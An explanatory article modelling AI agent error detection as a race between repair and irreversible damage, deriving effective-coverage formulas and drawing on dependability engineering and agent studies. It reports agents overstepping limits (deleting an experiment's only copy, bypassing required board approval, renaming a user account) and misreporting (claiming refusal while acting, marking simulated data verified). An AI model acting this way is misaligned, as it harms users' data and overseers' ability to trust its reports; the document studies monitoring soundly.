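# A competing-risks model of error detection and damage in AI agent runs

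## Why detecting an error is not enough

An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. It runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next command, often for dozens or hundreds of steps with nobody watching. Agents make mistakes and repair many of them. Whether a mistake ruins the task depends on which comes first, the repair or the damage. Medical statisticians have long used competing-risks analysis for similar questions, since a patient can die of only one cause. For agents, the method considers two times, both measured from when the error occurs. One is the time until something finds and corrects the error, and the other is the time until nobody can undo its consequences.

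Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, describe a run in which the repair lost by a wide margin. They studied coding agents that work at a command line, on tasks where an automatic test judges only the final state of the machine. In this run GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose history the program Git keeps. At step 2 the agent ran a command to locate the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing, and the agent read the silence as success. It had not moved. (The command itself suggests why there was no complaint: if the search comes back empty, the shell "moves" to the folder it is already in, which is perfectly legal.)

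At step 6 the agent ran a command to set up a branch, again saw no output, and began writing the site in the wrong folder. Git normally prints an error when that command is run outside a repository, so the missing error is odd, and seeing one might have saved the run. The agent wrote pages for the next sixteen steps without seeing an error. The message "not a git repository" first appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to add the finished site to Git.

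An *error* is a wrong decision or a wrong state that may lead to failure but has not done so yet. In this run, the error was the agent's false belief, from step 2 on, about which folder it was in. *Detection* is the moment when the agent, a monitor or a person identifies the error. That could hardly have happened before step 23 unless someone had looked for the error. The *point of no return*, or lock-in, is the moment after which nobody can undo the error's consequences, and Zhao and colleagues place it at step 6. *Failure* is the final outcome, a task not done or a required condition violated. Most of the successful runs in the same study contained at least one error, so an error does not always lead to failure.

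The agent therefore had four steps to save the task. The message was accurate, but it came seventeen steps after those four had passed.

Zhao and colleagues mark lock-in in hindsight, at the step after which they saw no correct recovery. They say explicitly that this does not prove recovery impossible, so "no return" is too strong if taken literally. Somebody could presumably have moved the finished pages into the repository at step 23. The researchers also picked this run because the gap was especially wide; in other runs the first visible sign comes before lock-in.

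### Hazards and competing risks

The *hazard* of an event is the chance that it happens in the next step, given that it has not happened yet. A detector with a hazard of 10% finds 10% of the errors still open at each step, not 10% of all errors.

*Competing risks* are events where whichever happens first prevents the others or makes them irrelevant. For an open error, the two events are a timely repair and the point of no return. Detecting the error after that point may still be useful, because it can stop a run that will fail or warn the user, but it can't make the task succeed.

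In a hypothetical example, a system starts with 1,000 open errors. At each step, it finds and repairs 10% of the errors still open, another 40% pass the point of no return, and the remaining half stay open for the next step.

| Step after the error | Still open at the start | Repaired in time | Past the point of no return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 | 400 |
| 2 | 500 | 50 | 200 |
| 3 | 250 | 25 | 100 |
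| All later steps | 125 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | | 200 | 800 |

The detector is as good at finding errors at step 3 as at step 1, but it makes only a quarter as many repairs because damage has left fewer errors that can still be repaired. Without damage, the same detector would find 65% of the errors within ten steps, 99.5% within fifty, and eventually all of them.

So the detector's *eventual detection probability*, the share of errors it would detect at some time if damage never cut the process short, is 100%. Its *effective coverage*, the share of errors that the system detects and corrects before the point of no return, is 20%. Lowering the damage hazard from 40% to 10% raises effective coverage to 50% without any change to the detector. With a detection hazard of 1% and a damage hazard of 49%, effective coverage falls to 2%, but the eventual detection probability is still 100%.

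Suppose every attempt at the task in the wrong-directory run ends with the same Git command, and that command always exposes a wrong folder. Eventual detection is then certain. But if lock-in always comes by step 6, before the command runs, effective coverage is zero, and no improvement to the final check will change it. A test that gives a monitor complete transcripts and counts the errors it flags measures something close to eventual detection, so a monitor can score well on it and still save almost no runs.

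Detection also has to lead to repair. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. In 31% of the runs, something flagged that the run had gone off course, but the response never removed the wrong state. This result is partly due to the sample, which excludes runs that a good response rescued, and a language model did the annotation. The study doesn't measure how often detection leads to repair, but it does show that failed runs with a raised alarm are common.

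### Coverage in fault-tolerant computing

Engineers met the same problem in the 1960s, in computers that carried spare parts. A spare is useful only if the machine detects that a part has failed, identifies which one, and switches over before the fault does lasting harm. In 1969, Bouricius, Carter and Schneider at IBM combined these requirements into one parameter, the coverage factor. They defined it as the probability of "surviving a failure without irreparable damage", according to Bobbio (1990) in *Dependability analysis of fault-tolerant systems*. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, call the introduction of coverage the major event in reliability modelling of that period. The idea may be slightly older, since Bavuso (1979), in *Trends in Reliability Modeling Technology for Fault Tolerant Systems*, traces it to work by Roth and colleagues in 1967.

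A machine with nine spares and a coverage of 0.9 survives nine faults in a row with probability 0.9⁹, or about 39%. Adding more spares does not raise that probability.

The single number leaves out time. Bavuso, working on flight-control computers at NASA, saw the effect of this in a model of a multiprocessor that failed whenever a second fault occurred during recovery from an earlier one. Increasing the number of memory modules from eight to ten made the modelled system more likely to fail. Bavuso attributed this to the additional faults that come with additional hardware, some of which occur during a recovery.

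Dugan and Trivedi (1989), in *Coverage Modeling for Dependability Analysis of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, modelled coverage as the outcome of a recovery process that takes time and that other events can interrupt. They found that a policy of trying to recover from a passing error, instead of disconnecting the affected component at once, can make the whole system less reliable. This happens when error detection is well short of perfect, because the recovery attempt may leave behind an error that goes undetected. The result should interest anyone who builds agents that repair their own work.

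Geist's progress report for NASA, *Sufficiency and Necessity in Reliability Modeling*, shows the race most clearly. It expresses coverage as the probability that the recovery time is no longer than the time to the next fault, and describes recovery and interference as processes "in competition". Replacing "time to the next fault" with "time to the point of no return" gives effective coverage.

Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, then made coverage a function of time, the probability that the system has dealt with a fault within a given time of its occurrence. The curve rises and levels off, usually below one, because the system never handles some faults. The older models used the level it approaches as a constant value for coverage. Arlat and colleagues needed the whole curve because they were measuring coverage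 in almost 20,000 experiments, which forced false signals onto the pins of chips in a working network.

For hardware, though, the share of faults eventually handled mattered much more than how quickly they were handled. In *Advanced Fault Tree Applications using HARP*, Dugan, Bavuso and Boyd (1993) put typical recovery times in milliseconds and the time between faults in weeks or months, so a second fault rarely interrupts recovery. In their worked example, a computer with three processors and two memories, the probability of system failure from such an interruption is about 4.5 in ten billion. The probability of system failure from a single fault that the recovery procedure fails to handle is about 3.5 in a hundred thousand, nearly 80,000 times as high. Arlat and colleagues likewise found that, within the usual range of hardware, the share eventually handled had the most influence, and they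 advised experimenters to concentrate on estimating it.

That advice doesn't transfer to agents. An agent's checks and the damage it causes both happen at the pace of its own steps, and in the median failed run in the coding-agent study, there was a single step between the decisive error and lock-in. When checks and damage proceed at similar speeds, how fast the curve rises matters as well as its final level.

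### What changes when the machine is an agent

The basic structure of classical dependability theory applies to agents. An agent's error can lie dormant, spread, be detected and be repaired, and the theory has a term for each. Avižienis and colleagues would call the wrong folder a latent error from step 2 to step 23, meaning it was present but undetected. Checkpoints (saved states to return to) and independent checks also carry over, up to a point. Wang and colleagues explain where the older theory needs changing, and two of their points apply directly to the two clocks.

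An agent's wrong state can be a false belief, such as "I am inside the repository". Computer memory can carry an error-correcting code, which makes a flipped bit detectable because the stored data no longer matches the code. The agent's belief has no comparable check, since the working record holds the false sentence exactly as the agent wrote it. Somebody has to compare the sentence with the world to find the error. Listing the folder's contents at step 3 would have revealed it, but an agent has little reason to look when it already believes it knows the answer. The error and the failure to detect it can therefore have the same cause, which fits poorly with a theory developed for random and independent faults.

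The other change is that an agent's actions reach systems it does not control. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that was told to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a repository. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory to an earlier checkpoint would clear the false belief that it had asked Alex, but the account would keep its new name. A restored agent can even add to the damage by repeating an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment. Because the model writes each request afresh, the repeat may differ enough from the original to get through a filter for duplicates. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would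 have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs.

The source of the damage also differs. In the hardware models, the event that interrupts recovery is typically a second fault, unrelated to the one under repair. In the wrong-directory run, the agent's own competent work did the damage, page by page, without a second fault. A faster agent would have reached lock-in sooner. The damage hazard for an agent therefore depends partly on its design, including how soon it acts on what it believes and how hard those actions are to reverse.

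### The hazard of failing is a separate quantity

Other work on agents also uses hazards, which are easy to confuse with the two described here. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures how an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer. In February 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord published *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, in which he gave up an earlier hypothesis that agents fail at a constant rate over the length of a task. He changed his mind because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted METR's data with a Weibull distribution. Its parameter *k* is 1 when the hazard is constant and below 1 when the hazard declines. Hamilton found that *k* was about 0.6 for AI agents and about 0.37 for humans.

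That clock starts when the task starts, and it stops at failure. The clocks for detection and damage start only once an error exists. The quantities are related, roughly as follows:

failures per step ≈ errors per step × (1 − effective coverage)

An agent that makes an error every 20 steps and repairs 80% of its errors in time fails about once in 100 steps, as often as an agent that makes an error every 100 steps and never repairs any. Their success rates would look the same, but the first agent would fail about five times as often without its repairs.

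We therefore can't draw definite conclusions from a *k* of 0.6 about either of the two hazards that start at an error. The decline could occur because agents make fewer errors once they are well into a task, or because they catch more of them in time. It could also result from pooling tasks of unequal difficulty, since the runs that survive longest are disproportionately those on easy tasks. Distinguishing between these explanations requires records of individual runs that show when the error occurred.

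## Defining the events and choosing the clock

The record of a run is a list of commands, outputs and remarks by the agent, with no labels for "error" or "point of no return". Somebody has to decide what those words mean before measuring anything, and two careful people can get different numbers from the same run. The model needs four events: the error, its detection, the completed response and the point of no return. The response is complete when the wrong state is gone or the run has safely stopped. The system saves the task if

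D + R < B

where D is the time from the error to its detection, R the time from detection to the completed response, and B the time from the error to the point of no return.

### Three timestamps

Zhao and colleagues marked three steps in each of 1,184 failed runs. The *decisive error* is the one that determined the eventual failure, which need not be the first error in the run. *Lock-in* is their point of no return. The *first observable sign* is the first output that shows something is wrong, if there is one. Two intervals follow:

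fix window = lock-in − decisive error

observability lag = first observable sign − lock-in

For the wrong-directory run, they are 4 and 17 steps. The lag is negative when the sign comes before lock-in, so a lag of −3 would leave the agent three steps to act on the sign.

A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, drafted the labels, and two people then read each run in full and decided the final labels. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels and was at least 0.94 for the three timestamps. The timestamp kappa is weighted to count near misses as partial agreement, so placing lock-in one step apart lowers it very little. This weighting is lenient because many fix windows are only a step or two long. Both people also started from the same machine draft, which probably raised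 their agreement.

Even when annotators agree on the lock-in step, the error may still have been recoverable after it, because "unrecoverable" means only that the researchers saw no recovery. In the wrong-directory run, nothing happened at step 6 to make a correction useless. If a monitor had raised the alarm at step 10 and the agent had then moved its files, the same annotators would have had no reason to put lock-in at step 6. The lock-in timestamp depends partly on the absence of the detector that a designer may want to evaluate, so the fix window probably underestimates how long a good monitor would have. A more direct test would be to stop the run at step 10, tell a competent agent or person about the error, and see whether they can still finish the task.

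The three timestamps also exist only for failed runs. Every error in that sample caused damage before it was detected, so calculating effective coverage from these runs alone would always give zero.

### When the error begins

Other researchers date the error differently. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, looked for the first mistake in 2,518 runs on coding, computer-use and science tasks. A step counts as an error for them if it meets three conditions:

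- It is a decision that changes something, as opposed to merely reading.
- It is wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time, without hindsight.
- It sends the task away from any path that could still solve it.

Their annotators reached a kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on which step it was.

In the wrong-directory run, the step at which the error occurs can depend on the condition about evidence. A command that moves into a folder normally prints nothing, so silence at step 2 was reasonable evidence of success. A strict annotator might excuse step 2 and date the error to step 6, when Git commands that normally print something printed nothing. The fix window would then shrink from four steps to zero.

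Rahman and colleagues evidently intend the condition about paths loosely, because they allow a later step to offset the error and save the run. Read literally, the condition would leave no path after the error, and therefore no fix window.

Wang and colleagues go back further, to the failure's origin, which is the earliest step at which the run's state went wrong in a way that led to the failure. For 88 of their runs, other researchers had already labelled a decisive step, meaning the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. The origin and the decisive step were the same in 40 runs. The origin came earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. When it came earlier, this was usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on.

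Moving the start back three steps adds three steps to both D and B, so it does not change which event comes first in a given run. It does change the hazards, because the same events now occur over a longer time. It also changes which errors count. If a wrong plan is already an error, every bad plan that an agent corrects before acting on it becomes a successful repair, and effective coverage goes up without any change to the agent.

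Rahman and colleagues found that in about 43% of failed runs, the trouble built up gradually, with no single turning point. A two-clock model can't time these runs because the failure has no identifiable start, so anyone using the model should report how many runs they left out.

### Detection and the completed response

An agent can see a sign of its error without detecting the error, so the first observable sign does not reliably mark the moment of detection. In another run from Zhao and colleagues, an agent had to create a shared folder and tried to do it with `sudo`, a program that runs a command with administrator rights. The shell returned "sudo: not found", meaning that the program was not installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and eventually built the folder in the wrong place. It probably did have permission. Its second attempt joined two commands so that the shell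 would run the second only if the first succeeded, and the `sudo` error came from the second, so the shell had presumably just created the folder. The evidence against the agent's belief appeared before the agent formed it, but the agent never detected the error.

Errors can also be half-detected. Wang and colleagues describe an agent assigned to check an answer. It noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. In 14 of their runs, an agent only expressed doubt, with a remark such as "please verify", and nobody acted on it. A usable rule is to count a detection only when the agent, a monitor or a person identifies the specific error. A looser rule gives shorter detection times and longer response times, so the choice matters less if D and R are always considered together.

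The end of the response also needs a careful definition. In the typical response that Wang and colleagues saw, the agent made a new plan that changed its next action but kept the belief behind the trouble, and the trouble came back in another form. Steps that look right don't prove that the agent has repaired the error. Among the failed coding and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, 84% ended on a step that was correct by itself. They therefore count a run as recovered only if it finally solves the task. This works as long as failing the task is the only thing that can go wrong.

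### Kinds of point of no return

Rahman and colleagues describe a run in which the disk filled up while an agent was building a project. The agent cleared the largest directory it could find and carried on, and the run passed its test. The directory had held the only copy of a long-running experiment, so weeks of computation were lost.

B is infinite for the task, which never reached a point of no return, but zero for the experiment, which reached it at the moment of deletion. Scoring by the final outcome misses the damage to the experiment. If an annotator decides the deletion is not an error, because the task could still succeed, there is nothing to detect. If the annotator decides it is an error, the run counts as a recovery. Rahman and colleagues therefore ran a separate safety audit, with language models as judges, and found 65 unsafe actions across their runs. The judges considered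 75% of them irreversible.

So "no return" needs an object, and one error can have several values of B.

*The task can no longer succeed.* The wrong-directory run is an example, with the reservations above. This kind of B depends on the agent's skill and on how many steps it has left, so a stronger model or a larger step budget can change when it occurs.

Whether an external effect is irreversible depends partly on who is trying to undo it. In *No Task Fails Every Time*, Khurdi (2026) tested nine models on simulated customer-service and IT-support systems. After each run, a program compared the whole database with its starting state, so no language model had to judge the damage. On one task, a model from the company Mistral caused damage in 12 of 16 runs. In nine of those, it deleted an unrelated record and had no tool to restore it. A database administrator with a backup might have been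 able to.

*The agent has bypassed an authorization, although the data can be restored.* In another of Khurdi's tasks, a change to an IT system needed a board's approval, and the correct behaviour was to stop and wait for it. At least one model from each of the six families tested made the change without approval in some runs, and the worst did so in 12 of 16. The technical damage is one database field, which anyone with access can reset. But Khurdi writes that resetting it "does not restore an authorization that was never obtained". The board could presumably approve the change afterwards, and the organisation would have to decide whether that repairs the breach.

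If the breach itself is the error, B is zero and any later detection comes too late. Only a check before the act can help, and the clocks must start at the decision to go ahead for that check to have any time. One model family made the change while saying it had refused. A monitor that relied on the agent's own account would never detect this, however much time it had.

*The error has spread into many later steps.* In some of the multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task, so the agents that produced the answer never received the real question. Every later step, even if done competently, depended on the mistake.

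Spread is the hardest of these events to assign a time to because it happens gradually. Rahman and colleagues measured it by how often one wrong step follows another. In coding tasks, 3% of the steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%. If each step depended only on the one before it, streaks of wrong steps would last 1.7 steps on average in coding and 2.4 in computer use. The wrong state can last much longer than the streak because an agent can do good work on top of an error. For example, writing a good web page in the wrong folder is arguably a correct step. It is better to count what depends on the error and to choose in advance the point at which spread is recorded, such as when another agent first acts on the false belief or when the repair would take more steps than the run has left.

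These dates need separate calculations, because a detector can catch an error in time to save the task but after the data is lost. If a single number is unavoidable, B should be the earliest point of no return that matters to the person asking.

### Steps, minutes or external changes

An analyst also has to choose the unit of time. Steps are the obvious unit for an agent, but Wang and colleagues list others, including tool calls, tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), wall-clock time and changes to outside systems. These units can give very different measures of the same run. In one run, an agent took 98 actions over 22 minutes but made only two external changes: it renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent a message to the wrong colleague. It made both changes within about the first 17 actions, before it spent 81 turns waiting.

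If the agent worked at an even pace of about 13 seconds per action, a monitor that first looked at this run after five minutes would find the following.

| Clock | Whole run | By the five-minute check | Share already past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 22 minutes | 5 minutes | 23% |
| Agent actions | 98 | about 22 | 23% |
| External changes | 2 | 2 | 100% |

This detection is early by the first two clocks, with more than three quarters of the run remaining, but too late to prevent anything by the clock of external changes. It could still avoid most of the waiting and perhaps rescue the task.

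Changing the unit cannot reverse the order of events that have already happened. But comparing delays measured on different clocks, or applying a delay measured on one agent to another, can mislead. Suppose the point of no return comes 30 actions after the error, and the monitor needs five minutes to detect the error. An agent that takes 13 seconds per action reaches that point in six and a half minutes, so the monitor detects the error in time. A newer model that takes three seconds per action reaches it in a minute and a half, before the monitor can detect the error. A record that counted only steps would give B = 30 for both agents and would not show this difference.

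Steps are a good clock when the agent's own actions produce both the damage and the evidence, as in the wrong-directory run. Wall-clock time is better when a person reviews the work, or when damage happens without the agent, as when a scheduled email goes out at nine o'clock. Counting external changes suits cases where the harm lies outside the agent's workspace, but it gives a coarse clock. The Alex Turner run had only two such changes, and the first was the renaming itself. Tokens mostly measure cost. Recording the time of day and any external change at every step takes little effort and makes it possible to convert between clocks later.

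The share of the run completed is a poor clock, although it makes long and short runs look comparable. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into eighty. A detection delay of ten steps would then be half of the short run but an eighth of the long one, so the agent that failed repeatedly would appear to have caught its error sooner.

### How car safety engineering sets the limit

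Car makers have to solve a similar problem, and they have a standard for it. ISO 26262 covers the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It defines the *fault tolerant time interval* as the minimum time from a fault to a possible hazardous event, as Jones, Gangadhar and colleagues (2024), in *Process Improvements for Determining Fault Tolerant Time Intervals*, explain. (ISO is currently revising the part of the standard that contains this definition.) *Centralization potential of automotive E/E architectures* (2024) gives the rule that goes with it:

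detection interval + reaction interval < fault tolerant time interval

This rule requires D + R < B instead of assigning it a probability. The reaction interval ends when the system reaches a safe state, so an alarm alone does not satisfy the rule.

Two features of the car version would be worth copying. First, *Correct and Control Complex IoT Systems* (2020), which adapts the intervals to software, defines the limit as the time to a possible failure if the protective mechanism is not activated. This definition removes the circularity in lock-in, because B no longer depends on how good the detector is. Second, there can be more than one limit. In *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021), each safety goal has its own interval, so preventing a collision and preventing a false shutdown are separate races.

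B is hard to measure under the standard. Denomme, Hooson and Winkelman (2019), in *A Fault Tolerant Time Interval Process for Functional Safety Development*, complain that the standard requires engineers to identify and divide the interval but offers very little guidance on how. Engineers know when the fault began, often because they injected it themselves, but according to Jones and colleagues they have relied on subjective judgement to decide when the hazardous event starts. Jones and colleagues propose a hazard score from 0 to 100, calculated from factors such as distance, relative speed and visibility. The clock stops when the score crosses a threshold, which is still set by judgement but is fixed beforehand and is the same for every test. The shortest time found for each hazard becomes its limit.

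A guarantee should use the minimum of B. If the longest possible D + R is shorter than the shortest possible B, the response always comes in time, regardless of how often each value occurs. This requires an upper bound on detection time, which some hardware can provide. *AXI-REALM* (2025) describes a monitoring unit for the connections inside a chip. The unit sets a time limit for each stage of a data transfer and reports a fault when a stage exceeds it. Detection therefore never takes longer than the largest limit, and in the tested configuration the processor reacted within 400 clock cycles.

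An agent's command can also have a time limit, which bounds the time it takes to detect a hang. Nobody knows how to set such a limit for a false belief. D may be infinite, and the smallest B is zero for a deletion or an unauthorized change. The designer can then guarantee detection before damage only by controlling B, for example by delaying deletions for longer than a review takes.

For everything else, we need the whole distribution of fix windows to work out how often the response comes in time. Take ten hypothetical errors with fix windows of 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps, and a system that always needs four steps to detect and repair an error. The minimum window is one step, so the system can't guarantee a repair in time. It repairs the four errors with windows longer than four steps, or 40%, even though the mean window is 8.4 steps. That rate may be worth having for a website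 but unacceptable for a hospital database.

Probabilities apply to an agent's errors, even though an agent is software, because the errors vary between runs of the same task. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) could suggest otherwise, since it classes software faults as systematic, meaning that they come from the design or specification, and attaches probabilistic targets to random hardware failures. But Khurdi repeated each task many times with the same model and settings, and in the main test, which used three models that had played no part in developing the method, no task led to damage in every run. The agents sampled their outputs with some randomness, as deployed agents usually do, so a distribution over repeated runs describes real variation in their behavior.

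### Definitions to write down first

The analysis needs a rule for ties, where detection and lock-in fall in the same step. Because fix windows are so short, counting a tie as a rescue or as a loss can change the result considerably. The right-hand column below shows one possible set of choices for the wrong-directory run.

| Definition | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Which decisions count as errors, and whether to judge them in hindsight | A false belief about the current folder, judged in hindsight; starts at step 2 |
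| What to do with failures that have no single origin | Leave them out and report their share |
| Who can detect the error, and what they must identify | The agent, a monitor or a person, by identifying the wrong folder |
| When the response is complete | The site's files are in the repository and new commands run there |
| Which point of no return counts, and how to find it | Loss of the task; the first step from which a second agent, told of the error, cannot finish |
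| The clock | Agent steps, with the time of day and external changes recorded at each step |
| Ties | A repair completed in the same step as lock-in is too late |
| Runs that end before either event | "Not detected by the last step", which is different from "never detected" |
| Guarantee or average | Average over repeated runs |

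## Calculating effective coverage

Effective coverage is the probability that the response is complete before the point of no return:

effective coverage = P(D + R ≤ B)

The earlier condition for saving the task used a strict inequality. Whether the inequality is strict matters only when time is counted in steps, because in continuous time an exact tie has probability zero.

Security engineers ask the same question about guards and intruders. *PC-EASI. Adversary Sequence Interruption Model* describes software that calculates the probability that a response force arrives before the intruders finish their task. The inputs cover detection, alarm assessment, communications, the delay the intruders face, and response time.

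### Adding up the possible detection times

Suppose first that the response is instant, so R = 0. Take a short interval of length dt around some time t after the error. The chance that detection falls in that interval is f(t)dt, where f is the probability density of D. The detection is useful if damage has not yet struck, which has probability S(t) = P(B > t). If the two times are independent, we can multiply these probabilities and add the results over all values of t:

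effective coverage = ∫ f(t) S(t) dt, from 0 to infinity

The formula also works when some errors are never detected. The area under f is then c, the probability that an error is eventually detected, instead of 1.

Independence is a strong assumption. Suppose detection takes either 2 or 6 minutes and damage takes either 4 or 8, with each value equally likely. If the times are independent, damage comes first only when detection takes 6 minutes and damage takes 4, so effective coverage is 75%. If the errors that are slow to detect are always the ones that do damage quickly, it is 50%. If the errors that are slow to detect are always the ones that do damage slowly, it is 100%. Someone who measured the two times on separate sets of errors could not tell these cases apart.

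In agent runs, errors that are harder to notice also seem easier to build on. An agent can easily miss a false belief that produces no error message and base later steps on it, whereas a command that fails with an error message is easy to notice and hard to build on. The formulas below assume that these two properties are independent, so they may somewhat overestimate effective coverage.

### Constant rates

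Now let both hazards be constant over time, with detection rate μ and damage rate β. An error escapes detection for a time t with probability e^(−μt), and it stays reversible for that long with probability e^(−βt). The density of D is then μe^(−μt), and the integral is

∫ μe^(−μt) e^(−βt) dt = μ / (μ + β)

*Completing a Task with Interruptions* (Nantais, Hlynka and Brill, 2020) works through the same integral for a task that has to finish before a randomly timed interruption. Constant rates also allow a shortcut, because the probabilities that the next event is a detection or damage stay proportional to those rates for as long as the error is open.

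For example, if μ is 0.2 per minute and β is 0.1 per minute, detection takes five minutes on average and damage takes ten. Effective coverage is 0.2/0.3, or 67%. Although detection is twice as fast on average, a third of errors cause damage before they are detected, because some damage comes early and some detections come late.

Effective coverage depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the damage rate. Doubling the detection rate raises it to 80%, and so does halving the damage rate. If an upgrade makes both the agent and its monitor twice as fast, effective coverage stays the same.

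If only a share c of errors is detectable at all, and those errors have the same damage rate as the others, the result is

effective coverage = c × μ / (μ + β)

With c = 0.9, the 67% in the example becomes 60%. Effective coverage can't exceed c, however fast detection is, or μ/(μ + β), even if the detector eventually finds every error.

These formulas assume that the race always runs to its end, but a run may stop first. The share of errors that the system has repaired by time t, with damage taken into account, is the cumulative incidence of repair:

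c × μ / (μ + β) × (1 − e^(−(μ+β)t))

If c is 1 and the example run stops five minutes after the error, there is a 52% chance that the error has been repaired, a 26% chance that it has passed the point of no return, and a 22% chance that it is still open. A test on harmless errors would give a figure of 63%, because the same detector would find that share of errors within five minutes if there were no damage.

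### Detection and damage in the same step

Most agents work in steps, and both events can then fall in the same one. Let p be the chance that a check finds an open error in a given step, let b be the chance that the step does irreversible damage, and let the two be independent. The error stays open with probability (1 − p)(1 − b), so the chance that the step settles the matter is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − b) = p + b − pb

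If the check acts before the damage in a step, every successful check prevents the damage, and effective coverage is p/(p + b − pb). If the check acts after the damage, a successful check prevents the damage only when it has not already happened in that step, and effective coverage is p(1 − b)/(p + b − pb).

With p = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the results are 0.77 and 0.54, although the detector and the damage are the same in both cases. The difference of 23 percentage points is the chance that detection and damage first occur in the same step, where the order within the step determines which comes first.

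In the hypothetical table with 1,000 open errors, each error was either repaired, lost or still open at the end of a step, so there were no ties. Effective coverage is therefore 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%. If the two events had been independent, with the same chances of 10% and 40%, effective coverage would have been 22% with the check first and 13% with the damage first.

The rule that a repair in the same step as lock-in comes too late is right for a monitor that reads the log afterwards, because it acts after lock-in. A monitor that has to approve each command before it runs acts before any lock-in in that step.

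The order matters by the same factor for every detector. Wang and Lu (2026), in *On Completion Times under Memoryless Catastrophe*, study a task that a catastrophe can wipe out at any step with a fixed probability. In their model the catastrophe acts first, so a task that would take t steps has to survive t chances of catastrophe. Applied to an open error, their success probability becomes

effective coverage = Σ (1 − b)^t × P(D = t)

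If the check runs before the chance of damage at each step, a run has to avoid damage only t − 1 times for the error to be detected at step t. Each term in the sum loses one factor of (1 − b), so moving the same check from after the chance of damage to before it multiplies effective coverage by 1/(1 − b), regardless of how the detection times are distributed. The gain is 43% at b = 0.3 and 1% at b = 0.01. In practice, the check may get worse when it moves, since it no longer has access to the command's output.

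### When the response takes time

Under a constant damage rate, a response delay is easy to include. After detection, the error has to stay reversible for another R minutes. The chance of that is e^(−βR), however long the error has already been open, so a fixed delay multiplies effective coverage by this factor:

effective coverage = c × μ / (μ + β) × e^(−βR)

With β = 0.1 and R = 5, the factor is 0.61. In the example with μ = 0.2 and c = 1, this reduces effective coverage from 67% to 40%. Even instant detection of every error would give an effective coverage of only 61%. Doubling the speed of the detector would raise effective coverage from 40% to 49%, while halving the response time would raise it to 52%. If time is counted in steps, the factor is (1 − b)^R, which is 0.59 for b = 0.1 and R = 5.

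If the response time varies, the factor is the average of e^(−βR) over the delays. This average is at least as high as the factor calculated from the average delay. Suppose half the responses are instant and half take ten minutes. The average delay is still five minutes, but the factor is 0.68 instead of 0.61, because the instant responses stop every error they reach before it does damage and the ten-minute responses still stop more than a third of theirs.

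A monitor that can pause the agent has a short response time even if the repair takes longer, because a safe stop completes the response. This holds only for damage caused by the agent's own steps.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) similarly splits the recoverability of a harm into the probability of detecting it in time and the probability of remedying it once detected. In the example these are 67% and 61%, and their product is the 40% above. The probability of remedy is the same for early and late detections only because the damage rate is constant. If damage became more likely as an error aged, a slower detector would leave less time for each response, and a probability of remedy measured with a fast detector would be too high for a slow one.

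A response can also fail, so let w be the probability that it works. If the system gets only one attempt, effective coverage is multiplied by w. If the error stays open after a failed attempt and the detector can find it again with the same chances as before, successful repairs arrive at the rate wμ, and effective coverage for instant responses is wμ/(wμ + β). With w = 0.5 and the rates above, effective coverage is 33% with one attempt and 50% with repeated attempts.

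Repeated attempts may share the same flaw. If each new plan keeps the old false belief, as in the typical response that Wang and colleagues saw, it is likely to fail for the same reason as the last one. The formula for repeated attempts then overestimates the chance of success.

### Errors that the agent resolves anyway

Agents also resolve some of their errors just by continuing, for example when a later command overwrites a bad file. This self-recovery is a third competing risk. If it happens at a constant rate σ, the three results for an open error are

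saved by the detector = μ / (μ + σ + β)

saved by self-recovery = σ / (μ + σ + β)

lost = β / (μ + σ + β)

The table shows what happens to 100 errors with μ = 0.2, σ = 0.2 and β = 0.1 per minute, when every error is detectable and the response is instant.

| System | Saved by the detector | Saved by self-recovery | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recovery only | 0 | 67 | 33 |
| Detector only | 67 | 0 | 33 |
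| Both | 40 | 40 | 20 |

A log of the combined system would show 40 rescues by the detector. Switching the detector off would not cost 40 errors, though, since the losses would rise only from 20 to 33. The agent would have resolved the other 27 without help. The detector's real contribution is

μ / (μ + σ + β) × β / (σ + β)

The first factor is the share of errors that the detector catches before any other outcome occurs. The second is the chance that such an error would otherwise have ended in damage. The better an agent is at recovering by itself, the more a count of rescues overstates the monitor's benefit. A fair comparison needs runs with the monitor switched off, or with its alarms recorded but not acted on.

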